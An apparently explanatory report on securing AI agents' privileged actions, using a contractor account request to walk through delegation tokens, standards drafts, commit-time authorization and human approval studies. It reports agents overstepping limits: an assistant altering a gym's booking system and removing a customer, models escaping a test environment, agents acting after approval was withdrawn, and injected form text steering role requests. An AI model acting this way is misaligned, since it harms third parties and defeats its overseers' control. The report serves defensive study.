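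The finance director's answer comes with a token too. If that token names an agent as the actor, the service can reject the answer, because the company wants a person to decide. The service can also compare the actors on the two tokens, which would expose an agent that files the request on the manager's behalf and then approves it on the director's.

A token with no "act" field does not prove that a person is acting, because an agent impersonating the director also has a token without that field. To rely on these checks, the company therefore has to prevent agents from obtaining impersonation tokens or using people's passwords. That may be difficult, since giving personal and work credentials to agents has "quickly become a common pattern", according to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*.

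The approval service must also be able to identify the actor as an AI agent, because an actor can be a person, such as the administrator in one of RFC 8693's examples. McGuinness points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that existing standards provide no consistent way to classify actors. Until one exists, the company has to keep its own list of agents.

Someone could also steal the token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief with a copy would look like the support agent acting for the manager. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

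A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token. It also matters because exchanging a token does not link the new one to the old one. If the company cancels the manager's token after a theft, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company's software cancels that one too.

### Whether the manager wanted this change

Delegation records which agent acted and for whom, provided the sign-ins were genuine, and lets software tell the requester from the approver. It cannot show whether the manager wanted the particular change the agent requested. If a hidden line in the start-of-work form leads the agent to ask for a more powerful role, the token still accurately records that the agent is working for the manager.

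An incident in Australia illustrates the difference. ABC News reported it on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described it the next day. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo the removal. If the gym had recorded both the user and the assistant, it would have known whom to contact, but the other customer would still have lost their place.

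The directorate recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when those actions may affect other people. To catch this kind of mistake, the reviewer needs to see the user's original request. A reviewer who sees only "finance manager, through support agent, requests administrator role" can't tell whether the manager or the agent chose that role.

Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, treats what the agent is trying to accomplish, for whom and within what limits as a separate part of the problem from which software and people are involved. RFC 8693 mostly addresses the second part, although its scope field can set some limits.

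### Several agents in a chain

Suppose the manager asks an onboarding agent to prepare everything for the contractor, including a laptop and a building pass. The onboarding agent asks the support agent to set up the account, and the support agent sends the approval service a request that now involves three parties, the manager and the two agents.

RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one "act" field inside another. The outer field names the support agent, which is the current actor, and the inner field names the onboarding agent. However, the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only" and does not allow a service to use them when it decides on access. If an outside supplier runs the onboarding agent and the company does not fully trust it, an approval service that follows the standard can record the agent's name but cannot refuse the request on that basis.

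The company can refuse the onboarding agent one step earlier, at the support agent's software. The onboarding agent is still the current actor in the token that software receives, so the software may reject it. But then each service in the chain has to check the one before it, and the approval service has to trust that they all did.

It also has to trust that the list of agents is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges. One company's server might therefore keep the onboarding agent's name while another drops it. The paper proposes six ways to handle the chain, which differ partly in how much of it the recipient can see.

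A full delegation chain can show every service that receives the token which suppliers a company uses and which employee started a task. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the necessary information, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. Flanagan (2026) also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* For an account request inside one company, though, the approver needs the manager's real name.

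### The IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, was discussing many proposals for AI agents in 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has "no formal standing" there. A working group may adopt a draft and develop it further, but it is still not a standard at that stage. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives a similar warning about the proposals the IETF's OAuth group discussed that autumn.

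The most advanced of the drafts covered here is a framework called AIMS. An early version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), proposed applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. It treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs its own identifier and credentials. By December 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had taken on the draft.

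Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required* that existing standards do not handle requests for human approval in the middle of a task well. The CIBA standard comes close, but it requires the program to start the approval process, and an agent may learn that it needs approval only after it has tried to do something.

Lombardo describes a newer draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, that reverses the order. The support agent would first send the directory a request to create the contractor's account. If the directory requires approval, it would return a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to another program, such as the company's chat software, which would send it to the authorization server. The server would then obtain approval and issue a token for that transaction.

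The advantage is that the directory determines when approval is necessary. A hidden instruction that describes an administrator account as routine might fool the agent, but the agent would still receive the challenge. The company would have to make sure the server seeks approval from someone other than the requester. Otherwise, an impostor could approve their own request, as in the ServiceNow attack.

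Another draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), would reduce the number of approvals. A service's administrator would decide once to trust the platform that runs another company's agents. The service would then accept new agents from that platform, within its own access rules, without the administrator setting up each one. This resembles an Entra blueprint, where one consent also covers agents created later. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other standards.

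| Proposal | What it would add | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | A framework for using existing standards with agents | Working group draft |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Consistent use of "act" in different kinds of token | Individual draft; April version due to expire on 1 November |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Common rules for recording and checking a chain | Individual draft; June version due to expire on 17 December |
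| Workload Authorization Grant (Carleton and colleagues) | Access for agents without setting up each one | Individual draft |

Flanagan points out that two unrelated proposals for agent authorization are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A company building an approval service in late 2026 could rely on RFC 8693 for a request from a single agent, but it would have to set its own rules for chains of agents.

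### NIST's questions and the 600 answers

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to "bind agent identity with human identity" so that people can authorise what agents do. They also asked how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

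The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. It planned to do the same for AI agents, starting with those used inside companies that control both the agents and the systems they access. The first phase would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources.

The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In its response, SpruceID proposed that an agent needing more permissions should send its request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request should make sense to someone who has not followed the conversation, so that the approver can review it later. This would help the finance director, who might open the contractor's request the next morning.

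NIST's August post, which drew on the comments, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, because such an agent impersonates the employee and has all of their access. According to the post, human approval doesn't solve this problem, because frequent requests lead to approval fatigue and some agents can use the same kind of prompt to ask for a user's password, which would let them impersonate that user.

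In October NIST published a second post, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments but not a draft project description. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with no fixed deadline. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI", but it covers the same kind of agents. NIST has therefore not yet answered its question about binding an agent's identity to a person's.

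### What the six cyber agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies issued in May 2026 is more specific about human approval. It also covers attackers who pose as an agent, a kind of impersonation that the cases from early 2026 did not involve. Attackers can do this by stealing an agent's keys, which is easier if a company never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. Monitoring may miss the theft because the attacker's actions appear to come from an agent that the company trusts. An "act" field would then name the support agent even though the attacker sent the request.

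The agencies therefore want every agent to have its own keys and to prove its identity before each privileged action. They recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent or key that is not in it. They also want a central service to check permissions for every request, because they warn about programs that check permissions only at start-up. If the support agent starts at nine and the company withdraws its right to create accounts at noon, it should lose that right immediately.

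In another of their examples, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A delegation token would help if the logging system checked the insider's rights as well as the agent's.

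The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples of actions to review include system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They also recommend holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them, and classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them.

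The agencies' examples do not include creating accounts or assigning roles. Creating an administrator account should still count as high-impact, since its holder could carry out every action the agencies mention. A company might wrongly class this as low-risk if it judges reversibility by how quickly it can delete the account. Deleting the account does not undo what its holder has already done.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both the agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The agents' agreement may provide little assurance if they all rely on the same information, as two agents did in the study by Shapira and colleagues. For role assignments, a company would do better to use the agents' agreement as a filter and always ask a person as well.

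The recommendations on human approval also do not require the approver to be someone other than the requester, a condition that matters a great deal for privileged actions. The agencies recommend separation of duties, but between agents with different functions. A company could therefore follow the wording by asking the manager to confirm their own request.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for human approval after a test at OpenAI. The company had been testing the hacking ability of a group of models, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The models got out of the test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in other software, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. The agency recommended clear approval points for riskier activities and a way to reverse an agent's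 actions where necessary. The test suggests that a capable agent may find a way around an approval requirement that covers only one of its tools, so the directory itself should refuse changes that nobody has approved.

The agencies describe their guidance as general, and they "recommend" its practices without requiring them. RFC 8693 does contain mandatory rules, such as the one about earlier actors, but they bind only software that follows the standard, and a company may choose software that does not. US federal agencies, however, must follow NIST's older catalogue of controls, which requires approval for new accounts whether a person or an agent creates them. Other organisations can make the 2026 guidance binding on their suppliers by writing it into contracts, but they would need to add a rule that requesters may not approve their own requests.

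## Approvals tied to one exact change

Even when the right person approves a request, the wrong change can follow. Suppose the finance director approves the "invoice reader" role for the contractor at 10 a.m., and the support agent goes to assign a role at 2 p.m. By then the agent may be requesting a different role, the director may have withdrawn the approval, or an administrator may have added the right to change suppliers' bank details to "invoice reader". If the directory checks only that someone once gave approval, it will make the change in all three cases.

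Designs from mid and late 2026 are meant to close this gap with effect binding, which makes each approval apply to only one exact change. Some also check, at the moment of the change, that the approval is still valid.

### Gaps between approval and change

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about such gaps in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. One product let a user approve a command for one machine and then ran it on another, and one approval screen left out part of the command. In the other five, the approval was accurate at first, but something changed before the agent acted. For example, someone could rewrite a script after the user had approved running it.

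These products mostly run commands on users' computers, and none of the advisories involved assigning a role in a company directory. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories. The collection therefore shows that the gap exists in widely used software, but not how common it is.

Popular toolkits for building agents have the same gap. The approval features in LangChain and OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, run an approved action without rechecking whether the approval still holds. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested eight approval mechanisms to see whether someone could alter an action after a person had approved it. Three prevented this, one partly prevented it, and four did not. Five would also carry out an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. If the company had deleted the contractor's account in the meantime, the agent could create it again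 under the old approval.

A request can also stay the same while its effect changes, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. This can happen when a request contains a query, a default value or a shortcut name that the software looks up only when the request runs. Suppose the director approves giving "invoice reader" to everyone on the contractor list. If someone then adds ten names to the list, the agent can run the approved request and give ten more people access. The paper proposes trying out a risky action first, without making any changes, so that the user can approve its effect.

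### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is called commit-time authorization. To commit a change is to make it permanent, which in the contractor's case happens when the directory saves the role assignment. At that moment, there must be at least one complete and current justification for that exact change. A justification has up to five parts:

- The grant is the permission itself, here the finance director's approval.
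- The premises are facts that the approval depends on, such as what "invoice reader" allowed when the director approved it.
- The dependencies are steps that have to be complete first, such as the contractor signing a contract.
- The binding ties the justification to one request, with this account, this role and this end date.
- The eligibility condition requires the task behind the request to be still active. If the manager cancels the contractor's onboarding, requests left over from it are no longer eligible.

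Every justification needs a grant and a binding. The company decides which of the other parts a given kind of change requires.

Different systems hold these facts. The approval service stores the director's answer, the directory lists what the role allows, and the personnel system records whether the contractor has signed. Each system signs a claim about the fact it holds and marks the claim with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The agent can pass these identifiers along but cannot write or alter the claims.

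In symbols, let $\sigma$ be the current state of the company's systems and $c$ the exact change. Let $J$ be a justification with grant $g$, premises $P$, dependencies $O$, binding $b$ and eligibility condition $e$. With slightly simplified notation, $J$ is valid if

$$\mathrm{Shape}(J)\land\mathrm{Trusted}(J)\land\mathrm{Coherent}(J)\land\mathrm{Live}_\sigma(g,c)\land\mathrm{Current}_\sigma(P)\land\mathrm{Ready}_\sigma(O)\land\mathrm{Bound}(b,c)\land\mathrm{Eligible}_\sigma(e)$$

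The symbol $\land$ means "and", so all eight conditions must hold. Shape means that $J$ contains every required part exactly once. Trusted means that each claim comes from a system entitled to make it. Coherent means that all the claims refer to the same justification. The remaining conditions compare the five parts with the present situation: the grant is in force and covers this change, the premises are still true, the dependencies are complete, the binding matches the request, and the task is still eligible.

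A request may come with several justifications, for instance because two directors have approved it. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of them, one valid member is enough:

$$\mathrm{Allowed}(\sigma,c,\mathcal{C})\iff\exists J\in\mathcal{C}:\ \mathrm{Valid}(\sigma,c,J)$$

### Withdrawn, altered and mixed approvals

Suppose the director gives approval 3 when "invoice reader" is at version 7, which allows people to read invoices and nothing else.

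The contractor then takes another job, and the director withdraws approval 3 before the agent assigns the role. The account, the role and the request have not changed, so a check that only compares directory records would pass. Under commit-time authorization, the directory rejects the assignment because the approval is no longer valid.

Even if the director does not withdraw the approval, the directory refuses the request if the role has changed. If the agent asks for "payment approver" instead of "invoice reader", the request does not match the binding. If an administrator adds the right to change bank details to "invoice reader", making it version 8, the wording of the request stays the same, but the directory refuses it because the director approved version 7, which is now out of date.

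A mixture of two approvals is harder to catch. After the administrator creates version 8, the director gives approval 4 for it and then withdraws that approval, but nobody remembers to withdraw approval 3. The directory can now find a live grant from approval 3 and a correct statement of the role's current version from approval 4. Both claims are genuine, so software that checks them separately would accept both and assign the role, even though no approval in force covers version 8. The Coherent condition prevents this mistake because the two claims name different justifications.

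Commit-time authorization requires a single justification that supplies every part, whereas checking the parts separately would also allow different justifications to supply different parts. If the director had left approval 4 in place, the directory could assign the role under it even though approval 3 is out of date.

Mixed approvals have so far appeared only in tests that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so this danger is less well established than the others. But the check that guards against it took only seven lines of code in a version for LangChain.

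### Checking and saving in one step

Even a final check can miss a withdrawn approval, because the director may withdraw it after the directory checks it but before the directory saves the role assignment. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held support tickets. Software that reread both services before each change detected approvals withdrawn earlier, but missed those withdrawn just after it had read them.

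When one system holds all the relevant records, it can lock them, check them and save the change as a single step. The directory cannot lock records in a separate approval service, so that service issues a reservation, a single-use grant that covers one exact change and expires quickly, for example after a second. The directory uses up the reservation as it saves the assignment.

This leaves a short period in which withdrawing the approval has no effect. If the director changes their mind half a second after the approval service issues the reservation, the agent may still be able to assign the role. The period lasts until the reservation expires, plus an allowance for differences between the two systems' clocks. A company could make each withdrawal also remove any role the directory has just assigned under the same approval.

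The extra computing time is negligible. Compared with a simpler check that used the same reservations, Santos-Grueiro's software added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check. It added less than a millisecond on average to the whole exchange, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds, far less time than the director will take to answer.

Refusing good changes is a more serious problem. In one test, groups of 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval tied to the record's current version. Only one program in each group succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. The same would happen if a company approved 16 contractors for the finance group and tied each approval to the whole group record. Adding the first contractor would alter the record, and the other 15 would need new approvals. Tying the approvals to what the group can access would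 be better, because that does not change when someone joins. In a separate test, nine harmless changes all went through when the approvals depended only on relevant facts, but none did when the approvals depended on a counter for the whole service.

### How agents respond when an approval lapses

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice a withdrawn approval by giving five models 18 small tasks that required a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

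| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider blocked some of the requests.

Without a signal, the agents had no way to detect some changes, including withdrawn approvals. But they also missed many that they could have found with their ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, went ahead in 8 of 14 such cases. The notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none.

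A notice also has to reach the agent before it submits the change. In the notice condition, 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised changes came from runs in which it had prepared and submitted the change together, leaving no time for a notice. In LangChain, the agent cannot reconsider between the approval and the action. Santos-Grueiro altered the facts between the two in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting unauthorised changes. When the extra check was added, it blocked all 28.

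A more realistic test used coding agents that fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. The owner of the release process withdrew approval for publishing to the live system after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each took the test four times. The publishing service accepted all 12 unauthorised releases when it checked only the state of the code, and none when it also checked the approval. In 11 of the 12 runs with the approval check, the agent instead published to a test system, as instructed, for which it had separate approval. In the other run, the agent stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

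The zeros for the protected systems are less impressive than they look because several of these tests used the same rule for protection and scoring, so working software could only produce a zero. A more informative result is that the protection let valid changes through, including all 12 releases by the three stronger models when nobody had withdrawn the approval.

Judging agents only by whether they complete tasks would miss changes made after approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a common test of customer service agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway every time, and τ-bench's official scoring gave them full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

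### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved that, in a mathematical model of the system, every protected change has a valid justification when the system saves it. A computer checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They depend on several assumptions, each of which could fail in a company's directory:

- Every protected change goes through the check. An administration page that lets people assign roles directly would bypass it.
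- The check and the change happen as one step.
- The company's policy lists every fact that matters. If it leaves out the role's version, the directory will assign version 8 under an approval for version 7.
- For the guarantee about mixed approvals, the systems that sign claims do so honestly and never reuse an identifier.
- For the time limit on reservations, the clocks of the approval service and the directory differ by no more than a known amount.

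The proofs do not cover the Python programs that Santos-Grueiro tested, or what happens after a crash. They also assume that the approval is genuine. If an approval service accepts an impostor as the finance director, as ServiceNow's software accepted an outsider as an administrator, the grant it issues will still be live, exact and current.

### What the approver sees

The real director may also be misinformed. If the agent writes the description of the change, a hidden line in the start-of-work form could lead it to describe an administrator role as read access to invoices, and the director would unknowingly approve the administrator role.

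Three other designs address this more directly. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) covers agents that run commands on a user's computer. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) covers agents that use a web browser. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) focuses on the approval record and how software can check it before acting.

| Design | What the approver sees | What the system keeps | What the tests covered |
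|---|---|---|---|
| Weng | The real command, decoded, with its main risks | A code that identifies the approved action | Two public collections of commands, without live agents |
| Irshad and colleagues | The action, recipient and amount that the browser is about to send | The action, the decision and the outcome | 24 scenarios with live agents and a simulated approver |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A fixed set of evidence that the policy requires | The evidence, reviewer, decision and policy version | Records of past decisions and invented workflows |

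Weng calls the goal consent integrity. Trusted software, rather than the agent, must describe the action, including the facts that matter for security. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer for the approver. Only the approved action may run, which Weng enforces with a hash, a short code calculated from the action. If someone swaps in a different action after the approval, its hash does not match and the software refuses to run it.

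Weng built the software that describes and compares actions, but only assumed that the agent could not tamper with the display or bypass the software. The hardest part was describing commands accurately. In a public collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, the software let 10.0% through without a warning. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. Both problems come from the list of programs that the software trusts, since a longer list would let more misuse through and a shorter one would interrupt people even more often.

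Role assignments should be much easier to describe, because they have only a few fields, such as the account, the role and the end date. Software can display these without working out what a program does. It still has to explain what the role allows, since "invoice reader" may mean little to a director who has never seen its permissions.

Irshad and colleagues take the description shown to the user from the form the browser is about to send. In one of their tests, a button's label said it would save a draft, but the form behind it transferred money. An ordinary confirmation repeated the label, while the Verifiable Action Card showed the transfer, recipient and amount. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where a web page cannot change it, and "Deny" is the most prominent choice. When the browser sends the form, the software compares the recipient and amount with what the user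 approved. To protect role assignments made through a website, it would also have to compare the account, role and end date.

In the main set of trials, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without a confirmation, 72% with an ordinary one and never with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, almost as many as without any confirmation. However, the approver was simulated and refused every action that the software marked as high-risk, so the result shows that the software marked the attacks correctly, but not how often a busy director would take notice.

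Bindschaedler and colleagues keep each approval in a ledger to which the system can add entries but in which it cannot change old ones. For the contractor, the saved evidence might include the manager's request, the start-of-work form and the role's permissions. Before the change, a program called an adapter checks four things:

- The steps that led to the change included the required approval.
- The approver decided under the policy that was in force when the process began.
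- The change is the one the approver accepted. If the director shortened the contract from three months to two, the record must link the original request, the edit and the result.
- If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, the policy allowed it and the ledger has a new entry for it.

Only the adapter holds the credential needed to make the change. This matters more than the details of the ledger, because an agent that can create accounts with its own credential can bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents often run with access to the user's credentials.

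They tested the design only on reconstructed records and invented workflows. The software correctly judged all 999 invented workflows, rejecting those where an approval was missing, of the wrong type or absent from some possible paths. It also rebuilt records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance.

In their results, a rule that exempted supposedly low-risk translations from review conflicted with the recorded human decision in about 63% of the exempted cases. Exempting routine roles from approval could cause similar conflicts, so a company could test such a rule on its past access requests before it lets an agent assign "invoice reader" without asking.

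### Asking the approver on another device

The approver also needs to answer somewhere the agent cannot reach. One way to provide this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that lets a person use a program on one device and give consent on another (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*). *Asynchronous Authorization*, from the sign-in software company Auth0, recommends CIBA for agents' high-privilege tasks, such as releasing a new version of an application.

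The two devices normally belong to the same person, but a company can send the question to somebody else. In the contractor's case, the steps that Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* lists would work roughly like this:

1. The company's approval service sends a request to the authorization server. The request identifies the finance director and describes the change.
2. The server acknowledges the request, and the approval service asks at intervals whether there is an answer.
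3. The director's phone receives a notification, fetches the details from the server and displays them.
4. The director accepts or refuses, and the phone sends the answer to the server.
5. If the director accepted, the server gives the approval service a token.

The basic standard doesn't offer enough to convey the details in the third step. CIBA lets the requesting program include a message for the person, but it advises keeping that message "relatively short" and using a limited set of characters, as Heenan quotes in *binding_message uses possibly undefined "plain text" term*. The message could be "Approve access for new contractor", which is vague enough to hide a powerful role.

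*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a separate standard for sending detailed information, so a request can have fields for the account, role, groups and end date. Auth0 lets companies build the consent screen from these fields. The company can also have the server include the same fields in the token, and have the program that creates accounts refuse anything that doesn't match them. The director's screen and the resulting change would then be based on the same data.

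The approval service should send the request, because a misled agent could pick a lax approver or describe the change wrongly. The company also has to make each token single-use, because a program can normally reuse a token until it expires.

It is unclear how much the second device itself helps. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that tying approvals to exact actions and having trusted software write the display both helped considerably. Asking for approval on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But the simulated attackers could not take over that computer's display, so the tests left out one of the main dangers a phone protects against. Neither arrangement solved the problem of an agent that sends many requests until the approver accepts one.

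### A complete workflow for the contractor

Together, these parts form a workflow for the contractor's account. It assumes that the support agent can only draft the change and that a separate program has permission to create accounts and assign roles.

1. The manager signs in with a second factor and asks the agent for the account. The request carries a token that names both the manager and the agent.

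2. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields for the contractor's name, the role and its version, the groups, the end date and the reason. Software rejects unknown fields and any administrator role, then saves the draft so that the agent can no longer edit it. Course slides from UT Austin show a similar description for publishing a make-up quiz, with the student, the opening and closing times and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. The contractor's form could include the condition that no permissions are left over from an earlier account with the same name.

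3. The approval service chooses an approver from the list for that role and confirms that the person is not the requester. Here it chooses the finance director.

4. The service builds the approval screen from the saved draft and sends it to the director's phone. The screen also shows the manager's original words, so the director can see whether the agent has added anything. Any explanation that the agent wrote carries a label saying so.

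5. The director signs in on the phone and accepts. The service ties the answer to a hash of the draft. If the director wants a shorter contract, the service creates a new draft with its own hash.

6. The approval expires after a day if nobody has used it, and the director can withdraw it sooner.

7. Just before creating the account, the program checks that the approval is still in force, that the role is still at the same version, that the contractor has signed and that the manager has not cancelled the onboarding. The approval service then issues a reservation for a second.

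8. The program uses up the reservation as it creates the account and assigns the role. If the agent sends the request again, it gets the earlier result instead of a second account. The link for setting a password goes to the contractor and not to the agent.

9. The ledger keeps the manager's request, the draft, the screen that the director saw, the answer, the results of the final check and the new account's identifier.

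10. The program schedules the removal of the account, its role and its group memberships for the end date. It does this in the same step as creating the account, so a failure to schedule the removal also stops the creation.

The evidence for these steps varies a great deal.

| Part of the workflow | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Verified requester | Argument, supported by the ServiceNow and Instagram cases |
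| Fixed description of the change | Tested against software that tried to alter approved actions |
| Separate approver | Argument. None of these studies compared a separate approver with the requester |
| Separate channel | Tested, with no measurable benefit. The case for it rests on argument |
| Display written by trusted software | Tested with simulated approvers and language models, but not with people |
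| Expiry and single use | Tested in software, and proved for reservations in a mathematical model |
| Final check | Tested with live agents, and proved in a mathematical model |
| Record | Tested on reconstructed past decisions |
| Scheduled removal | Argument and established practice. None of these studies tested it |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence or used a company directory. The parts could also interfere with each other. For example, a strict final check will send more requests back to the director, who may then read each one less carefully.

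Tying each approval to one change can also make the combined effect of several changes harder to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. The finance director might approve the "invoice reader" role for the contractor on Monday, and the head of purchasing might approve a role that can change suppliers' bank details on Thursday. Each approval would be exact and current, but together they could let the contractor redirect a payment. The final check should repeat the search for forbidden combinations, because the account may have gained another role since the director answered.

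## How well people and automated checkers approve

The contractor's workflow depends on the finance director to notice a wrong role on the approval screen. None of the studies below tested administrators reviewing role assignments. The closest evidence comes from studies of security warnings, login prompts and coding agents.

### Habituation to warnings

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 people who were asked to install three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. They saw about five permission warnings a day, about a third of which concerned risky permissions. The share of risky apps they turned down fell from 87% at the start to 64% by the end.

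Participants who always saw the same warning design ended at 55%, while those who saw a changing design ended at 76%. Attention also partly recovered after a day without warnings, which should help an approver who sees only a few role assignments a week.

Installing a risky app had no bad consequences in the experiment, so some participants may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Approvers of role assignments could easily learn the same lesson, because nearly every request they see is genuine and a bad one may do no visible harm for months.

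Habituation can also affect rare requests. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning that they saw only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked. If the finance director approves expenses and holidays all day with the same button, they may tap it just as quickly for a monthly request for an administrator role. The company could show such requests on a different screen and make the director type the name of the role.

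### Repeated login prompts

Attackers can also wear an approver down. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to sign in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

Number matching makes it harder to carelessly approve someone else's sign-in. The sign-in screen shows a number, and the person has to type it into their phone to approve. Someone who isn't signing in can't see the number, but an attacker can still pose as IT support and tell them what to type.

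The remedy doesn't transfer directly to role assignments, because the finance director isn't looking at the manager's screen. For administrator roles, a company could have the director phone the manager and ask for the number, though this takes time.

The attack itself transfers more easily, because a misled agent can resubmit a refused request until someone approves it. *Approve What, Exactly?* found no limit on repeated requests within a run in any of the seven agent systems where it could measure this. An approval service should merge duplicate requests and stop taking new ones from an agent after several refusals.

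### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide the most data on approvals because they ask for them often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the software not to ask again about commands.

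Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 89% of the same commands.

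Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes don't explain why testers did worse later on.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). A survey can't show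 what caused the second difference, but it gives companies little reason to expect that telling approvers about past incidents will be enough.

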